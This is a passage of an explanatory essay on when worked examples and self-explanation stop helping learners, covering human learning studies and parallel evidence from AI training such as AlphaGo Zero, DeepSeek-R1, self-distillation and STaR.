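Overall, fading did not work better than pairs of examples and problems, although Reisslein and colleagues had expected it to. Kalyuga's figures suggest that students with less prior knowledge did slightly better with an example before each problem (0.28), and those with more did slightly better with fading (0.26). The fading schedule removed steps at the same rate for everyone, so it may have been too quick for some students and too slow for others.

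In a 2005 dissertation, which Kalyuga's review also covers, Reisslein varied how quickly worked steps were faded out. One group of engineering students got one fewer worked step with each example, another got one fewer with every second example, and a third solved problems from the start. Students with more prior knowledge did worse with slow fading than with fast fading (−0.47) or immediate problem solving (−0.42). Students with less prior knowledge did better with slow fading than with fast fading (1.30) or immediate problem solving (0.51). These last two figures imply that beginners learned less from fast fading than from having no worked steps. That may be chance, but it may also mean that removing guidance too quickly is worse for beginners than giving none.

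Designers of computer tutors call this problem the assistance dilemma. Learners get stuck or search at random when they have too little help, and can follow along without thinking when they have too much, much as most of the students in Renkl's 1997 study explained their examples only superficially. Leaving a step out of an example makes the student attempt it, and the attempt shows the teacher whether the student is ready to have another step removed.

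Some learners know too little to use help. Seufert (2003) gave students help with connecting a scientific text to its pictures. In Kalyuga's account, the students with the least knowledge lacked the basic concepts they needed to use it. The middle group gained a lot, with an effect size of 1.32 for direct explanations, while the most knowledgeable gained nothing. Kalyuga therefore counts the middle group as the novices. That choice makes the study fit expertise reversal, but the full results suggest that guidance is most useful to learners with an intermediate level of knowledge.

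How much help a person needs also depends on the task, so a student who is too advanced for guidance on one problem can still need it on a harder one. Lee and colleagues (2006) used a simulation to teach middle-school students about gases, and added pictures to it, such as a burner to represent temperature. When the lesson covered two quantities at a time, the pictures helped students who knew little science and hindered those who knew more. When it covered temperature, pressure and volume together, the pictures helped both groups.

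### From advanced students to advanced models

Kalyuga uses "expert" for anyone who can fluently do one narrow type of task, so even a preschool child could be an expert at folding paper. In the study by Reisslein and colleagues, the more knowledgeable students were those on an introductory course who did better on a 12-question test. On one question, students had to find the current through a 5-ohm lamp connected to a 9-volt battery, which takes a single division. The students who did better knew more than their classmates, but they had not mastered the subject and knew less than whoever wrote the lesson.

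The guidance in these experiments was also correct. Most of the experiments tested redundant guidance, but a few tested guidance in an unsuitable form. Atkinson and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment by Tarmizi and Sweller in which students had to piece together a geometry solution from a diagram and separate text. Students who studied these examples were slower on the test than students who solved problems, but the examples became useful once the researchers put the text into the diagram. This is a human counterpart to mismatched demonstrations, and it suggests that rewriting such demonstrations can make them useful.

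None of these experiments tested a teacher whose method was worse than the learner's own. Research on incorrect examples is a separate field, and those examples usually contain mistakes that a teacher chose for students to learn from. If an AI model gets worse after copying people less skilled than itself, expertise reversal doesn't explain why.

With those limits, the human evidence supports a second prediction, that demonstrations help less as the learner's own success rate rises and can even hinder learning, so the amount of guidance should depend on that rate. The human studies measured prior knowledge, usually with a test, so using the success rate instead is an inference, as is applying the prediction to AI models. Lost practice is the proposed explanation that applies most easily to models, because it involves neither working memory nor motivation. When developers use computation to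 train a model to copy solutions, they have less left for letting it make its own attempts.

Suppose a model solves one type of problem in 1 attempt out of 16 and another in 15 out of 16. Worked solutions should help much more with the first type, while on the second the model should gain more from its own attempts than from worked solutions. The success rate has to be measured separately for each type of problem, because a high average could hide hard problems on which the model still needs help. The prediction is less certain when the success rate is zero. A demonstration might be what the model needs, or it might be as useless as the explanations were to Seufert's least prepared students.

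The prediction would be wrong if demonstrations kept the same advantage over practice at every success rate. To test it, developers could give demonstrations to one copy of a model and let another copy use the same amount of computation on its own attempts. Comparing the two would show whether demonstrations had become less effective than practice. Developers would also need to compare the first copy with the original model to see whether the demonstrations had made it worse.

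## When explaining makes learning worse

Most of the students described so far explained material that followed general rules and that a teacher knew to be right. Explaining can fail to help, or even harm learning, when the rules have exceptions or when students explain their own, possibly wrong, answers. By 2016 there were enough such cases for Bethany Rittle-Johnson and the graduate student Abbey Loehr to review them in *Eliciting Explanations*, which Vanderbilt University's *Study* (2016) announced.

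### A rule with two exceptions

In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) had 240 people learn to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two types, Dax and Kez. The table shows how one round might have looked. It omits three features that made no difference, such as the number of doors.

| Colour | Feature | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Drives on glaciers | Dax |
| Silver | Made in Norway | Dax |
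| Purple | Used in mountain climbing | Dax |
| Red | Lightly insulated | Dax |
| Yellow | Has treads | Dax |
| Cyan | Drives in jungles | Kez |
| Magenta | Made in Africa | Kez |
| Olive | Has wheels | Kez |
| Maroon | Heavily insulated | Kez |
| Lime | Used on safaris | Kez |

Most of the vehicles called Daxes suit cold places and most of those called Kezes suit warm ones, but the red and maroon vehicles are exceptions. Someone who sorts by climate gets eight out of ten right, while someone who memorises the colours gets all ten, because no two vehicles share a colour.

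Participants guessed each vehicle's type, saw the correct answer and then had seven seconds to study the vehicle. Some explained aloud why it might be a Dax or a Kez, while others said whatever they were thinking. Everyone repeated the set until they completed a round without a mistake or had done 15 rounds. For some people in each group, the climate rule always held. For the others, the researchers picked two vehicles at random in each round to break the rule, so only the colours were reliable.

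When the rule had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never completed a perfect round, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the rule always held, the explainers learned slightly faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance (d = 0.26, p = 0.16).

On a test afterwards, the explainers were better than the others at matching a climate feature to a type (d = 0.40) and worse at matching a colour (d = −0.31). The researchers also described vehicles with conflicting features, such as a blue one (like a Dax) with light insulation (like most Kezes). Explainers followed the climate rule more often than the others did, even if they had seen that rule fail twice in every round.

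A participant faced with a lightly insulated Dax might have decided it was built for mild winters. Nobody knows how often people made excuses like this, because the researchers lost nearly all their recordings to a computer error.

In a second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Names and photographs were enough to identify the givers, but giving also followed patterns of age and personality. For example, younger and more outgoing people might rarely give. Some participants explained each person's behaviour as they studied, and others expected to explain it later. When the patterns had exceptions, the explainers made more mistakes (d = 0.54), and after five rounds they were still getting the exceptions wrong more often. When the patterns always held, explaining made no clear difference.

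Williams and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out the harm, so the results don't show how common it is. English grammar provides a more natural test because its rules have many exceptions. In two studies by Wylie and colleagues (2010 and 2011), adults learning English as a second language explained correct examples of grammar rules. They became better at stating the rules than learners who only studied the examples, but no better at applying them, even though explaining took much longer.

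Explaining may also not help when there is no pattern to find. In *No Causal Self‐Explanation Effect for Factual Knowledge*, 208 people learned fictional facts in a laboratory, and explaining the facts helped them remember no more than rereading did.

### Explaining one's own beliefs

In the vehicle experiment, participants at least knew the right answer before they explained it. In Kuhn and Katz's *Are self-explanations always beneficial?* (2009), middle-school students predicted the outcomes of an experiment, and some also explained their predictions by saying why each variable would or would not make a difference.

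The students who had explained their predictions were later worse at making claims based on evidence than those who had only predicted. They were more likely to defend a claim by describing how a cause might work, and to ignore whether the cause and effect actually went together. For example, a student who believes that music makes plants grow might defend the belief by explaining that the vibrations loosen the soil, even after seeing plants grow equally well with and without music.

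Many of the predictions were wrong, so explaining may have kept the students' attention on a mistaken theory. However, the study measured how students justified their claims and did not directly show that their false beliefs grew stronger.

Siegler (1995) compared explaining one's own answer with explaining a correct one. He worked with five-year-olds who had not yet mastered number conservation, the principle that rearranging objects does not change how many there are. If an adult spreads out one of two equal rows of counters, many children of this age think the longer row now has more.

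All the children tried problems like this and learned whether they were right. One group only got this feedback, another explained their own answers before getting it, and a third explained how the experimenter had known the correct answer. The children who explained the experimenter's answers got 62% of the questions right over four sessions, while those who explained their own got 48%. Isegoria's *Being asked to explain the experimenter’s reasoning produced considerably more learning* (2021) quotes these figures from a summary on the blog The Bulletproof Musician. On new problems, the children who explained their own answers did no better than those who only got feedback.

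Correctness may explain only part of the difference. The children who explained the experimenter's answer already knew it was right, and they also had to consider how another person saw the rows. The experiment suggests that explaining a wrong answer is a poor use of time, but it doesn't show that doing so makes the error worse.

People can benefit from explaining their own answers if most of those answers are right. Gagné and Smith (1962) asked some high-school boys to give a reason for each move as they worked on fairly easy problems, which they usually got right. These boys then did better on harder problems than boys who had not given reasons.

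### Better concepts and weaker procedures

Explaining one part of a lesson can leave less time for another, even when the material is correct. In *The double-edged effects of explanation prompts* (2011), Berthold, Röder and colleagues gave college students a computer-based lesson on tax law. Some students took notes, while others answered questions that required them to connect the steps to underlying principles. Berthold and Renkl had used similar questions with high-school students learning probability, such as "Why do you calculate the total possible outcome by multiplying?"

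The tax students who answered the questions wrote more about principles and understood the concepts better. But they did fewer calculations during the lesson and learned less about how to carry out the procedures. This may simply be because they got less practice, as advanced students do when they read solutions they could have worked out themselves.

Prompts to explain can also make learning worse. Große and Renkl (2006) asked students to look for similarities and differences between two ways of solving a problem. These students understood the concepts less well than students who studied the same examples without explaining them. The focus of a question seems to matter as much as whether students explain at all.

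The same trade-off could affect people who check AI models' work, though none of these studies tested that. An overseer who has to explain the main idea of a long proof might understand it better but check fewer of its calculations.

### Why explaining can favour a false belief

Williams and colleagues base their account on a philosophical theory that a good explanation shows a fact to be an instance of a broad pattern. To explain why a vehicle is a Dax, someone has to connect it with other Daxes. "It's the red one" identifies the vehicle without making that connection, so people who are trying to explain pay less attention to colour.

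The explainers learned the colours less well, which fits this account better than the idea that explaining makes people pay more attention to everything. The wording of the prompts doesn't explain the result either, since asking participants to explain one particular vehicle might have drawn attention to its peculiarities.

What counts as a broad pattern also depends on what people already believe. In *Explaining Constrains Causal Learning in Childhood*, Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues showed five-year-olds a machine that seemed to play music when an adult put certain blocks on it, though the adult was setting it off by remote control. Half the children explained each result, and the others only reported it.

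In one version, each of the eight blocks had two coloured Lego pieces attached. The colour of one piece predicted the music for all eight blocks, and the colour of the other for six. The researchers then asked about new blocks for which the two rules gave different answers. Walker, Williams and colleagues report in an earlier paper on the same 42 children, *Explaining Influences Children’s Reliance on Evidence and Prior Knowledge in Causal Induction*, that the explainers followed the perfect rule about 67% of the time and the other children about 40%.

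Another version replaced the less reliable colour with size. Big blocks usually set off the machine and small ones usually didn't, with two exceptions, while colour still predicted every result. Children tend to expect bigger objects to have more effect, so the size rule was now more plausible than the colour rule. The earlier paper reports that, among 72 children aged five and six, the explainers were this time less likely than the others to follow the rule that fitted all the evidence.

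Both results make sense if explaining leads children to prefer the explanation that accounts for the most evidence, including past experience as well as the blocks in front of them. This preference is often sensible, because when evidence is unreliable, people who ignore a few exceptions can end up with more accurate beliefs than people who take every observation at face value. But how well it works depends on how accurate their beliefs were to begin with.

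Explaining therefore seems to draw learners' attention to whatever makes the material fit together, whether that is a true principle, a rule with exceptions or a mistaken belief. Williams and colleagues apply their own version of this idea to the results of Kuhn and Katz and of Berthold and colleagues. Applying it to Siegler's experiment as well is an inference.

The idea also has to fit the evidence that explaining can correct mistakes. The boy who learned about blood circulation in Chi's 1994 experiment gave up a false belief by explaining the text, perhaps because the text gave him a better theory that made sense of every sentence. The people sorting vehicles had no better theory to find, because the only perfect method was to memorise ten colours.

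An experiment by Williams and Lombrozo (2010) fits this reading. Adults sorted robots, and an obvious rule worked for 75% of the robots while a subtler one worked for all of them. Those who explained were more likely to discover the subtler rule. Explaining may help people abandon a mistaken explanation when they can find a better one, and otherwise lead them to keep adjusting the mistaken one. The experiment with block sizes complicates this, because the better rule was easy to see and the explainers still preferred the one that seemed more plausible.

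### Learning from wrong answers

Teachers sometimes show students wrong solutions on purpose. For example, a handout might show 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4 rewritten as 5x − 2 = 3x + 4, giving x = 3. If the teacher marks the first step as wrong, a student who explains it has to find the fault, and may realise that the 5 multiplies everything in the bracket.

If the teacher presents the same step as right, the student has to find a reason for it and might decide that the 5 applies only to the x beside it. That reason fits the handout but will produce a wrong answer on every similar problem. The student could find the mistake by substituting 3 into the original equation, which gives 5 on one side and 13 on the other, but asking for an explanation of the step doesn't prompt that check.

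The mark matters because it changes what a satisfactory explanation has to achieve. This is an inference from research on coherence, but research on errors is consistent with it. Mera, Rodríguez and Marin-Garcia (2021), in *Unraveling the benefits of experiencing errors during learning*, conclude that making errors can improve learning when corrective feedback follows. Science texts can do something similar by stating a common misconception and then identifying it as false. A meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (2025), found that such texts consistently worked better than texts without a refutation.

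In Siegler and Chen (2008), children predicted how objects would displace water. Some explained only the correct outcome. Those who also explained why a common wrong prediction was wrong did best on new problems.

However, the average benefit of incorrect examples is small. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared incorrect examples with correct ones or with problem solving. The average effect was g = 0.136, which would put a typical learner who studied incorrect examples above about 55% of the comparison group. Incorrect examples helped more when learners had to explain the error or read an explanation of it than when they did neither, so learners seem to need to know both that an answer is wrong and why.

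Students also need to know enough to find the reason. *Finding and fixing errors in worked examples* (Große and Renkl, 2007) compared explaining a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions with explaining only correct ones. The mixture was better only for learners with enough prior knowledge. A student who has never met the rule for multiplying out brackets can see that a step is marked wrong without knowing what should replace it.

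Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer (2025) reviewed 40 studies of incorrect examples and also found that the benefits depend on students' prior knowledge, the difficulty of the task and how much support students get. *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary for teachers from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, suggests adding more error analysis as students gain expertise. If that is right, incorrect examples could become more useful at the point where ordinary worked examples stop helping.

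### What this predicts about unchecked answers

These results suggest a third prediction, that explaining unchecked answers will strengthen a learner's errors as readily as its knowledge. Suppose a student answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and then explains all 100 answers without finding out which are wrong. The student will have come up with reasons for the 20 wrong answers as well as the 80 right ones, and may find them equally convincing.

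The type of error should matter too. If the 20 mistakes are unrelated slips, the student's explanations for them probably won't fit together, and the student may notice that something is wrong. If they all come from the same misunderstanding about brackets, each explanation will seem to confirm the others. This is an inference from the evidence that explaining favours broad patterns, because none of these experiments compared the two kinds of mistake.

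The prediction goes further than the human evidence. Kuhn and Katz found harm, but it was in how students used evidence. The children in Siegler's study neither gained nor lost from explaining their own answers. No experiment described here measured whether errors and knowledge grow stronger at the same rate, so "as readily" is a guess. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that explaining an answer is not a reliable way to find out whether it is right.

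Applying the prediction to AI is a further inference, but it could be tested by giving overseers a set of AI solutions, some of them wrong. One group would explain the solutions with the errors marked, another would explain them unmarked, and a third would only read the unmarked solutions. If the prediction is right, the second group should repeat the errors on new problems more often than the third, and be more confident in those wrong answers. Without the third group, the test could not separate the effect of explaining a wrong answer from the effect of seeing one.

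Developers could test the prediction by training one copy of a model on explanations of all its own answers and another on the same number of explanations, but only of answers that an answer key confirms. The prediction would be wrong if training did not make the first copy more likely to repeat its original mistakes.

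## Human demonstrations that hold back stronger models

If AI models resemble the students in studies of worked examples, human demonstrations should become less useful as a model improves and may eventually hold it back. The best-known early evidence comes from the board game Go, where a program trained without human games overtook one that had learned from them.

### Human games in Go and StarCraft

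In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate human games, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and began by playing random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its training. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses both to look ahead. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion, so the network is trained to match the search's choices. It is also trained to predict the winner. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

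The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

By then the human games were inferior demonstrations, because they often showed worse moves than AlphaGo Zero would have chosen. They would have been excellent demonstrations in the first few hours, when it was playing almost at random. For example, it was slow to learn ladders, a capturing sequence that human beginners meet early on.

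This comparison shows that imitation alone has a limit, but not that starting with human games does lasting damage, because the human-trained network wasn't trained further through self-play. AlphaGo Master is a closer test because it learned first from human games and then from self-play. After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. But Master also relied on hand-designed descriptions of the board, so the human games may not explain its defeat.

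*Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports the opposite result for AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing that video game. AlphaStar started by imitating human games, and its later training kept rewarding it for following human strategies. It eventually ranked above 99.8% of active players. In a smaller experiment, a version that learned without human data ended up far weaker than one that only imitated people.

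The likely reason is that good strategies are harder to find by trial and error in StarCraft than in Go. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points, and even random play produces a winner, so every game offers something to learn from. AlphaStar had roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and couldn't see most of what its opponent was doing. To win, it had to gather resources, construct the right buildings, train an army and use it well, which random play almost never achieves.

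The two games differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. But Vinyals and colleagues also say that human data mattered for exploration. If they are right, human examples hold a learner back only once it can find something better without them.

### A language model that skipped demonstrations

*DeepSeek-R1* describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning straight after general training on text, skipping supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. Its success rate on problems from AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the most common answer from 16 attempts was used. The model also began to write much longer chains of thought, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches.

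Exploration was easier for R1-Zero than for AlphaStar because R1-Zero could already solve some problems. If a model has a 15.6% chance of solving a problem, a group of 16 attempts has a 93% chance of including at least one success for training to reinforce.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero learned partly from human writing. Its pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. It had therefore seen many solutions, though DeepSeek had not fine-tuned it on a chosen set of them.

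DeepSeek said it left out that step because human ways of reasoning might limit what the model explores. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), adds that human solutions often leave out "explicit reflection and verification". For instance, a textbook solution to 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4 usually doesn't show the author's false starts or a check that x = 7 satisfies the equation. If this is the problem, the demonstrations are mismatched, because they are correct but lack something the model needs.

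The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The introduction to *DeepSeek-R1* calls a similar idea a hypothesis, which is more accurate than the supplement's claim that the study demonstrates that fine-tuning may impede exploration. A proper test would fine-tune one copy of a model on human solutions but not another, then train both with the same reinforcement learning. The closest comparison in the paper is between R1-Zero and the finished model, R1, which differ in several ways at once.

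### Why DeepSeek brought demonstrations back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The model was also weak at tasks such as writing. For R1, DeepSeek therefore returned to the original base model and fine-tuned it on several thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. Humans may not have written all of these examples, since the Nature supplement lists a prompt "for producing a human-readable solution". DeepSeek then carried out further rounds of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

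The table shows scores, in percent, for R1-Zero, for the new model after its first demonstrations, and for the finished R1.

| Test | R1-Zero | After first demonstrations | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics contest) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
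| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |

The middle column describes a separate copy of the base model, before any reinforcement learning, so its lower AIME score doesn't mean that demonstrations damaged R1-Zero. The copy's score of 59.0% is a large gain over the 15.6% from which R1-Zero started, and it came from a few thousand examples, much as worked examples help beginners.

The finished R1 scores slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME, which has only 30 problems, and much higher on programming and following instructions. It scores lower on the Chinese contest and the science questions. Its training also covered general tasks and human preferences, so the demonstrations may not have caused either the gains or the losses.

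DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language because people preferred the more readable result, although this slightly lowered the model's performance. This suggests that a demonstration can be worth using even if it lowers accuracy somewhat, as long as it makes the model's work easier for an overseer to follow. Applying this to oversight is an inference, and it assumes that the readable reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which performance scores don't measure.

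### Answers that cut the reasoning short

An experiment on medical questions provides more direct evidence of harm. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, a small model that reasons at length before answering, on about 20,000 questions whose answers came without a chain of thought. Its accuracy on new questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. The test had 1,000 questions, so the drop in accuracy is very unlikely to be due to chance.

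Fine-tuning a model on demonstrations that give the diagnosis straight away makes it more likely to diagnose immediately and less likely to reason at length first, even if the reasoning would have led to the right answer.

Shorter reasoning does not always reduce accuracy, though. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on its own fresh answers, keeping only those both correct and short. On five mathematics tests, its average response shrank from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while its accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.9%. The medical model may therefore have lost accuracy because of which reasoning it dropped rather than how much.

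Zhao and colleagues also trained a larger model on fixed batches of its own correct, short answers, collecting a new batch only seven times. This version lost substantial accuracy. Even a model's own correct answers may become poor demonstrations if the model has changed since writing them.

### A copy that has seen the answer

Shenfeld and colleagues' remedy is a form of self-distillation, which means training a model to match another copy of itself. The student copy sees only the question. The teacher copy also sees the demonstration and an instruction to write its own response, including its thinking. The student writes an attempt, and at each token the teacher computes its own probabilities for what comes next. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

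In its basic form, training tries to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)}\right]$$

Here x is the question, c is the demonstration and y is the student's attempt. The numerator is the probability that the student produces y, and the denominator is the probability that the teacher does. E is the average over the student's attempts.

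Suppose that, at some point, the student has a 60% chance of answering at once and a 40% chance of checking first, while the teacher's probabilities are 10% and 90%. That point adds about 0.75 to the total, and it would add nothing if the two copies agreed. Training makes the student more likely to check. (In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results from a variant that weights the comparison by the teacher's probabilities.)

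The demonstration therefore influences what the student writes without setting its length or style. With the same medical answers, this method raised accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7% and kept the average response at 4,180 tokens. Since the answers were useful when learned from this way, they were mismatched as demonstrations, not poor in quality. The result applies to short answers from any source, whether or not people wrote them.

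Another test measured how much the teacher gains from seeing a demonstration. A different model had to pick the right command for a software tool, and it succeeded 42% of the time by itself and 100% of the time when shown the correct example. The researchers read 50 of its responses and found valid reasoning in all of them, which suggests it wasn't just copying the example.

The remedy works only if the model can make sense of the demonstration. On chemistry questions, a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training changes) did worse with the remedy than with ordinary fine-tuning. With the remedy, a model with 7 billion parameters scored four points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, and one with 14 billion scored seven points higher. Training with the remedy also took about four times as long.

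The remedy can also make a model worse. In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B, another model that reasons at length, using solutions to mathematics problems. The model's AIME score fell from 73.5% to 63.7%. When they turned off its long reasoning during training and turned it back on for the test, the model scored 73.3%.

He and colleagues suggest that the method has trouble telling mistakes from the false starts that are part of useful exploration in long reasoning. Redundancy could be another reason, because Qwen3-4B could already solve most of the AIME problems, whereas the medical model had much more to learn. No one has directly tested either explanation.

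### Whose solutions a model should learn from

He and colleagues also compared solutions from different sources for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 25 can make 46 (3 × 7 + 25). They fine-tuned copies of the model Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 to 6,500 solutions from each source.

| Source of the solutions | Solved in one try | Solved within four tries |
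|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 41.0% | 63.9% |
| The model's own attempts, correct ones only | 55.2% | 76.8% |
| LLaMA-70B, a larger model, correct ones only | 60.5% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, correct ones only | 61.7% | 77.5% |
| The model's revisions of earlier attempts, unfiltered | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| The model's revisions of earlier attempts, correct ones only | 63.0% | 81.0% |
| A copy of the model after reinforcement learning, unfiltered | 88.3% | 91.9% |

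He and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from its own text than from another model's, and that a close match matters more than the teacher's skill. Their figures only partly support this. The model's own correct attempts were less useful than solutions from either outside model. The most useful solutions came from a copy of the model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning to solve about 91% of the puzzles, so this teacher was much more skilled as well as closely matched.

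Training on each of these sources improved the model. Even training on the unfiltered revisions, some of which were wrong, raised the score above 41.0%. Filtering the revisions added another ten points, which fits the prediction that a learner gains less from explanations when nobody has checked the answers.

Demonstrations were less helpful in the paper's main experiments, which used two newer models on harder mathematics and programming problems. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 raised its average score on eight tests only from 49.8% to 50.0%. Training it on its own correct attempts at the same questions raised the average to 54.3%. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct improved from 41.1% to 42.4% with DeepSeek-R1's solutions and to 46.7% with its own correct ones.

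Qwen3-4B-Instruct got worse on some tests after training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which its average score doesn't show. It fell from 9.8% to 7.3% on a set of olympiad problems and from 61.8% to 57.2% on a programming test. DeepSeek-R1 is better at math, scoring 79.8% on AIME against 59.6% for the smaller model, so its solutions were probably not inferior. A mismatch between the style of the solutions and the smaller model's own style is a more likely cause, though He and colleagues didn't test this by rewriting the solutions in the smaller model's style.

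Rewriting did help in research that Yu and colleagues review. Chandra and colleagues (2025) found that solutions paraphrased by a language model could be better for training than solutions written by people, even when the paraphrases contained errors.

The models' improvement from training on their own attempts also shows that a model can learn from demonstrations of what it can already do. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of four, training on the successful attempt can teach it to solve the problem more reliably.

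### Which results resemble expertise reversal

Most of the experiments here tested models at only one level of ability, so they can show that demonstrations did harm, but not that the same demonstrations would have helped a weaker model. The closest evidence of both effects comes from models that read images as well as text. Yu and colleagues report that fine-tuning such a model on demonstrations before reinforcement learning helped mainly when the model was weak, and could do harm when it was strong.

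That finding may not apply to other models. The same survey cites Limozin and colleagues (2026), who traced some of the reported advantages of newer methods over training on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning to bugs in the training software. After they fixed the bugs, the older method did best.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports another possible case, this time in prompting. It notes that putting a few worked examples in a prompt can substantially improve a model's reasoning. But when DeepSeek tested R1, such examples consistently made it perform worse, and the company advises users to just describe the problem. This is what one would expect if the examples had become redundant. The evidence is weak, though, because the benefit and the harm occurred in different models and the paper gives no figures for the harm.

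The experiments by He and colleagues also fit the pattern. Outside solutions were better than the model's own for Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 41% of its puzzles, and worse for the newer models on harder tasks. Attributing this difference to the models' ability is an inference from comparing the two sets of experiments, and the tasks or the teachers could explain it instead.

The other harmful results have different causes. The human Go games eventually showed worse play than the learner's own, which the experiments on students didn't test. The medical answers were in the wrong form, like the geometry examples that students found useful only after researchers moved the text into the diagram. A more advanced student might have coped better with the geometry examples, but the medical answers did harm because they made the model lose its existing habit of long reasoning.

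These results moderately support the prediction that demonstrations help less as a learner's success rate rises. They also suggest that a model's success rate without demonstrations isn't enough to decide when to stop using them. Olmo-3-7B-Think answered fewer than a third of the medical questions correctly, so it still had a lot to learn, but copying the answers made it worse. Developers would also need to check the form of the demonstrations.

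### Whether the models had surpassed people

Only the Go programs clearly surpassed the best humans. AlphaGo Master started from human games and still beat top professionals 60–0 online, so learning from them first doesn't prevent a program from surpassing people. AlphaStar played better than nearly everyone, but not better than all the top professionals. R1-Zero beat the average human entrant on AIME, which is much easier than beating the best ones. Neither Shenfeld and colleagues nor He and colleagues compared their models with people. The most capable models now are far stronger than any of the language models in these experiments.

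Human demonstrations can therefore make a model worse long before it outperforms the people who wrote them. When demonstrations do make a model worse, developers can't conclude that it has surpassed those people until they have ruled out a mismatch and compared the demonstrations with the model's own attempts. AlphaGo Zero's developers could make that comparison easily, because the rules of Go determine who has won even when no human understands the moves.

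## Models trained on their own explanations of correct answers

When expert solutions stop helping a model, developers can keep the final answers and let the model write the reasoning.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, tried this with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that is tiny by today's standards. They had thousands of questions with answers, but only about ten examples of written reasoning. Each round of training had four steps:

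1. GPT-J attempts every question, writing its reasoning before its answer.
2. A program keeps the attempts that reach the correct answer.
3. For each question that GPT-J got wrong, the program shows it the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads there.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of GPT-J on all the successful reasoning, after deleting the answers from the prompts.

The new copy then makes the attempts in the next round. Without the third step, the model would learn nothing from the questions it can't yet solve.

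On a five-option multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. It scored 68.8% when trained on its own correct attempts, and 72.5% when the training data also included explanations it wrote after seeing the correct answer. The last gain is only just larger than chance would usually produce on 1,221 questions.

On grade-school word problems, the explanations made almost no difference: accuracy was 10.7% with them and 10.1% without. But they covered only about 0.5% of the training questions, fewer than 40 problems, so they could hardly have helped much. GPT-J may have known too little mathematics to work out how to reach most of the answers, even when it was shown them. That would fit the prediction that learners need enough knowledge to explain the material, but Zelikman and colleagues don't say why the explanations covered so few problems.

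They also tried having the model make more varied attempts at each question instead of using the explanations. This produced worse models than using neither method, because varied attempts more often reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

### Two conditions for a useful explanation

In ExPO, Zhou and colleagues apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning and try to explain why it works. They argue that a good training sample is one that the current model is reasonably likely to write and whose reasoning makes the correct answer more probable.

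Expert solutions usually meet the second condition but often fail the first. For 9!/8!, the expert solution in the dataset writes out both products and cancels them in one line. The model's own explanation defines a factorial, shows that 9! = 9 × 8!, and only then divides. The model is more likely to write an explanation like this because it matches the model's own style. The model's failed attempts also match that style, but they don't lead to the right answer.

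The second condition follows from how a model's success rate adds up. For a question q with correct answer a*, the success rate is

$$J(q) = \sum_{c} \pi(c \mid q)\,\pi(a^{*} \mid q, c)$$

where c is a chain of thought, π(c | q) is the probability that the model writes it, and π(a* | q, c) is the probability that the correct answer follows. Suppose a model uses two lines of reasoning equally often, and one leads to the right answer 40% of the time and the other 10%. Its success rate is 25%. If training makes it use the better one 60% of the time, the rate rises to 28%.

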